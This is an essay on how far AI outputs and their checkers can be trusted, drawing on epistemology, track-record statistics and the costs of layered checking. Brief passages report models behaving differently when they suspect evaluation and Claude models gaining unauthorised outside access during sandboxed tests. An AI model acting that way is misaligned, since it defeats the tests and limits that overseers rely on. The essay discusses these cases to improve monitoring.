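To estimate how many errors its AI checkers miss, the law firm tested them on wrong answers that its lawyers had caught. The estimate depends on the lawyers having judged those answers correctly, which nobody checked. A senior lawyer could check, but the senior lawyer's own judgments would then be unchecked. Mathematicians are in a similar position with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No person is likely to read all 17 million lines, so mathematicians rely on the programs that checked the proof and the people who vouch for those programs.

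### The regress of checking

Taken to its limit, the demand for checks makes it impossible to rely on anything.

1. Nobody should rely on a result until someone or something has checked it.
2. A check is a cognitive task too, and its result ("this answer is right") can be wrong.
3. Therefore nobody should rely on a check until someone or something has checked the check.

The same reasoning applies to the check on the check, and so on without end.

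Premise 1 is too strong. Under the break-even rule, the law firm should use an answer unchecked if the AI is rarely wrong or its mistakes do little harm. A better premise is that nobody should rely on a result without good reason to think the error rate is low enough for what is at stake. This premise does not require the firm to check every result, but it still leads to a regress, because the firm's reason for thinking the error rate is low comes from past checks, and it needs a reason to trust those.

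Ancient Greek sceptics made the same argument about reasons for belief, and philosophers have proposed several answers, all of which have equivalents in checking. A person can stop at a few things they trust directly, let separate pieces of evidence support one another, or trust a source because it has usually been right.

### Depending on experts

Long before AI, people relied on results they hadn't checked. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data alone took about 50 physicists roughly 50 years of combined work. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

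Hardwig argued that someone can have good reasons to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that somebody else has that evidence. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can ask other experts whether an expert is any good, but then has to rely on those experts too. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

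Hardwig also claimed that an expert's word is not itself evidence for what the expert says. Ben Almassi objected in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) that experts depend on each other's word much as laypeople do, so on Hardwig's view they would often lack evidence too. Whether or not we call it evidence, an expert's word should make a listener more confident if experts of that kind are usually right.

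AI raises a harder problem for Hardwig's account, which requires the chain of people relying on each other to end with someone who has the evidence. No such person exists for a proof that an AI wrote and only programs have read. *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (Hardwig, 1991) also bases trust on the expert's character, including honesty and care. It is unclear what would count as good character in a program, so anyone relying on one needs another kind of evidence.

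### A small base that people trust directly

Mathematicians and philosophers had this debate after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their computer checked nearly 2,000 configurations, far too much work to do by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, but they accepted this one partly because they believed that computers are reliable, which is a claim about the physical world. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who accept theorems on the word of a genius called Simon, even when nobody else can prove them. An appeal to a computer has the same form as "Simon says",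 although people have good evidence that computers calculate correctly. Trusting an AI that announces a theorem without a proof that others can check is much more like trusting Simon than trusting Appel and Haken's program was.

Tyler Burge replied in 1998 by comparing computers to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on remembering what yesterday's work established, without first testing whether human memory is reliable. Burge called the right to rely on memory this way an "entitlement". A review of *Cognition through Understanding*, a collection of Burge's essays, explains that people have a justification when they can cite good reasons for a belief, but can have an entitlement without being able to cite any. On Burge's view, people are entitled to trust both memory and a computer that carries out their reasoning for them, unless they have a specific reason for doubt,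 so the regress stops at these sources.

Burge's reply works well for proof checkers such as Lean's kernel, because a mathematician could follow each step, but less well for a language model's opinion that a proof is right. Nobody can follow how the model reached that opinion, and the known error rates of such models are a specific reason to doubt it. In 2019 John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argued that scientists shouldn't trust even ordinary computer simulations by default, and that they need empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory to rely on them. Even if the law firm is entitled to trust its AI, it still has to know the error rate to decide whether a $30 check is worth making.

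A trusted base also protects only the work it covers. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that Appel and Haken's proof required people to examine about 10,000 further cases by hand, and that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this. Critics worried about errors in the code, but nobody seemed bothered about errors in the handwork. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, says the proof did contain mistakes that needed fixing. Lipton, a computer scientist, tended to believe it anyway, partly because he knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming. In 2005 the proof checker Coq verified a version of the whole proof, so mathematicians no longer have to trust the handwork.

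### Checks that support one another

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. The paper lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and qualifications, signs of bias, and track records. Novices usually can't judge the arguments, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other can't. Goldman warned that a polished debater can give the same impression. A chatbot can too, because it can produce fluent answers to objections whether or not it is right.

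Goldman showed that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if the second expert is as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Suppose an AI's answer has a 90% chance of being right, and a checker approves 95% of right answers. If the checker also approves 95% of wrong ones, its approval leaves the chance at 90%, and so would approval from a thousand copies of it. If it approves only 50% of wrong ones, its approval raises the chance to 94%.

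Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely. Two sessions of one AI model have only the first kind, because they share the same training.

Independent checkers can estimate each other's detection rates without an answer key. Suppose a lawyer and an AI separately check 1,000 answers. The lawyer finds 40 errors, the AI finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. The lawyer found 24 of the 30 errors the AI found, or 80%, and the AI found 24 of the 40 the lawyer found, or 60%. If they miss errors independently, these percentages estimate their detection rates. There should then be about 50 errors in total (40/0.8), of which they have found 46.

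Nobody had to trust either checker's detection rate in advance, although somebody does have to confirm that the errors they found are real. But suppose there are another 20 errors that neither can detect. The two lists would look the same, and the firm would think that four errors remained when there were really 24. The firm can't tell from the lists whether the checkers are independent. Goldman suggests asking how each expert reached the conclusion, and the firm could likewise ask whether its checkers read the same summary or went back to the original cases.

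### A record of reliability

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't judge an expert's answers when the expert gives them, but some become easy to judge later. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a client can learn whether an AI correctly predicted a court's ruling, and a driver can tell whether the repair an AI recommended fixed the car.

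In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a theory of trust in computers called *computational reliabilism*. It extends Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this theory, people can be justified in accepting a program's results without understanding how it produced them, if the program is reliable. Durán and Formanek named four sources of evidence that a program is reliable: tests against its specification and the real world, checks on whether its results hold when its assumptions change, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

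Critics of reliabilism ask which process the record is about. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of legal questions, 95% of bankruptcy questions, and 70% of bankruptcy questions about foreign companies. A question about a foreign company's bankruptcy belongs to all three groups, and reliabilism doesn't determine which rate applies. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the "generality problem" in 1998. In practice, the firm should use the narrowest group for which it has enough past cases. For unusual questions, it may then have no useful record.

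Laurence BonJour raised another objection in 1980. He imagined a man who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. The man's beliefs come from a reliable process, yet it seems unreasonable for him to hold them. Durán and Formanek partly answer this objection by asking for evidence that a process is reliable. BonJour's point is clearly right for someone choosing whether to use an AI, since they can't base that choice on reliability that nobody has evidence of.

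In January 2026 Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, applied the theory to a person and an AI working together. They ask when a third party, such as a patient, should accept the pair's result. They count past complementarity, meaning that the pair did better than either alone, as one sign that the pair is reliable. They also look for evidence that the method meets the field's scientific standards, and that the organisation trains its staff, monitors results and manages updates.

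Ferrario and colleagues say that complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No pair can beat an AI that never makes a mistake, but a person who always accepts its answers will be perfectly reliable. A pair can also beat both its members and still be unreliable. If the doctor is right 55% of the time, the AI 60% and the pair 62%, complementarity shouldn't reassure the patient, because the pair is still wrong 38% of the time. That error rate is more useful to the patient, though a hospital deciding whether to keep both the doctor and the AI would learn more from complementarity.

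### How much a record can support

Suppose that the law firm checks n answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e and errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e that makes this chance 5%. Any higher error rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20. For all but small n, the bound is about

3/n

| Checks without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Cost at $30 a check |
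|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $900 |
| 300 | 1% | $9,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $90,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $9 million |

The firm's break-even error rate was 2.1%, so about 143 checks in a row without an error would be enough for it to stop checking every answer. But if the AI's true error rate is 1%, which is below break-even, the chance of such a run is only 24%. The firm should plan for a longer record with a few errors in it. Six errors in 600 answers, for example, give an upper bound of about 2.0%, which is also below break-even.

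The bound is a cautious limit on how high the error rate could plausibly be. The break-even rule uses the average estimate instead. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that average would be 1/302, or 0.33%, after 300 clean checks.

Imperfect checks make a record look better than it is. If the checker catches 80% of errors, 300 clean checks support an upper bound of 1.25% on the error rate instead of 1% (3/(300 × 0.8)). However long the record gets, it provides no evidence about kinds of error that the checker can't detect.

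Some tasks need an error rate so low that confirming it would take an impractical number of checks. At 20 checks a week, 300,000 checks would take almost 290 years. If a single mistake could be disastrous, the user needs other evidence, such as a formal proof, or a way to limit or reverse the damage.

### When a record stops applying

An AI's track record applies only to cases like those in it. An AI that has answered 300 employment law questions correctly has no record on tax law, and its record may not apply to next year's employment law if the legislation changes.

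A new model version is also a different process, so the firm has to start its 300 checks again. At 20 a week, they take 15 weeks, and another version may arrive before they are finished. Epoch was testing Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and its successor in November. The firm can shorten the process by keeping its old questions and confirmed answers and testing each new version on them, provided the developer hasn't trained the model on them. Goldman allowed people to infer that a proven expert's students are probably good too. A firm that trusts a new version because the old one was reliable is making a similar inference. It should treat the old version's record as a reason to expect good results, not as a substitute for 300 clean checks of the new one.

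It also matters who compiled the record. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Buyers should be similarly cautious about accuracy figures from an AI's developer, especially if the developer chose which tests to publish.

Models that recognise tests create a newer problem, because they may make fewer mistakes in tests than at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose that a model makes mistakes on 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and on 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but only 10% of ordinary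 tasks, its error rate will be 1.2% in testing and 4.6% at work. More tests of the same kind would make the firm more confident in the 1.2% figure, which is too low for ordinary work.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, an AI judge linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These audits also look for problems such as deception. Suspecting a test won't give a model more legal knowledge, though it might make the model search more thoroughly.

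For ordinary work, the firm can avoid most of this problem by checking a random sample of real answers, chosen after the AI has given them. The AI then can't tell which answers somebody will check. This doesn't work for rare and dangerous behaviour, because the harm may happen before anyone looks at the sample.

A search of past records can miss things too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. An AI search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

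Finding all four known incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain. AISI tested a monitor for cheating by AI models on examples that people had identified by hand, and still treats the monitor's count as a minimum, which is sensible for a checker that may miss things.

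### When to stop adding checks

Another layer of checking is worth adding while the errors it newly catches are worth more than it costs:

remaining error rate × share newly caught × L > cost of the layer

Suppose a first check cuts the law firm's error rate from 5% to 1%. A second checker makes some of the same mistakes as the first, so it catches only 40% of the remaining errors, and a third catches 20% of the errors still left. A wrong answer costs $2,000.

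| Layer | Errors before | Share newly caught | Errors after | Worth per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 80% | 1% | $80 |
| Second | 1% | 40% | 0.6% | $8 |
| Third | 0.6% | 20% | 0.48% | $2.40 |

The second layer is worth $8 per answer, so the firm should use a 50-cent AI check but not a $30 check by a lawyer. Redoing each rejected answer also costs $100. If each layer rejects 2% of good answers, this expense reduces the value of the second layer to about $5.60 and the third to about 29 cents, so the firm should stop after two layers.

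If a wrong answer costs $100,000, the second layer is worth about $400 per answer and the third about $120, before subtracting the cost of redoing answers. Even the lawyer's check is then worth adding. At the original loss, an independent second checker that caught 80% of the remaining errors would be worth $16 per answer, so the firm could pay up to $8 more for it than for the correlated one.

Checking the checkers takes less work than the first check because it doesn't have to cover every case. Suppose a lawyer checks 1,000 answers for $30,000, a second lawyer rechecks one in 20 of them for $1,500, and a partner rechecks one in 20 of those for about $75. Even if this continued forever, the total would never exceed about $31,600. The extra levels are therefore affordable, but each provides less evidence than the one below. If the second lawyer finds no mistakes in 50 rechecks, the first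 lawyer could still have been wrong on up to about 6% of the answers. The partner rechecks only two or three answers, which would reveal careless work but not a small error rate.

### What true results alone don't give

Even a perfectly reliable AI might leave its users without the understanding they need. Hardwig imagines hearing from a leading physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, without having any idea what that means. The listener may know the statement is true but can't do much with it.

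In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills described understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, give the explanation in their own words and apply it to similar cases. A person can accept a true claim from a reliable source without gaining any of these abilities, so someone who gets a correct answer from an AI may still not understand why it is correct.

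That argument seems right, but it doesn't mean that AI is bad for understanding. An AI can also teach, although the learner still has to do some of the work. No one has time to understand everything they rely on, as the 99 physicists show, so the practical question is which results a person needs to understand.

Suppose one legal memo in ten leads to a question in court, and the client loses $2,000 if the lawyer can't answer it. Understanding a memo is then worth up to $200, even if the memo is correct. The firm can test this understanding by changing one fact in the case and asking the lawyer to explain, without using AI, how the conclusion would change. A lawyer who needs only a filing deadline has no such reason to study how the AI found it.

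Understanding can also be the purpose of the work. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour proof reflected a desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem is true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. In *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (September 2026), Cook wrote that everyone accepts the theorem, but that no proof yet lets a reader see why four colours are enough. Another computer check of the theorem would not help a mathematician who wants that explanation.

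Many philosophers find it worse to defer to others on moral questions than on factual ones. Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but knows it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Her belief may be true and well supported. But she can't explain why eating meat is wrong, and if she gives it up, she does so because of what her friend said and not because of whatever makes eating meat wrong. Hills argues that acting for the right reasons requires moral understanding.

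Defenders of moral deference reply that other people's interests can matter more than one's own understanding. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argued that someone who could reduce the risk of wronging others by deferring to a better judge should do so. Paulina Sliwa argued in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often ask friends for moral advice when a decision is hard or they suspect they are biased, and that this is sensible. If a doctor's own judgment would lead to an unfair choice between two patients, the patient who loses out does not benefit from the doctor having reached that judgment alone. These replies are strong when the adviser is more reliable, though Eleanor would still do well to ask her friend why.

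A moral adviser's reliability is much harder to establish. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath asked why moral deference seems odd if there are moral facts that some people know better than others. One explanation she discusses is that people have no independent way to score moral judgments. They can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather, but they can judge moral advice only by their own moral views or someone else's.

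This also limits what a record can show about an AI's moral advice. If 300 people approve of 300 of its answers, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on how often such people would disagree with it, but not on how often it is wrong. Users can still separate the factual parts of a moral question from the moral judgment. A hospital can record how accurately an AI predicts whether a treatment will prolong a patient's life, and rely on those predictions. It has no comparable record for whether the extra months are worth the pain, so the patient should make that judgment after hearing any reasons the AI gives.
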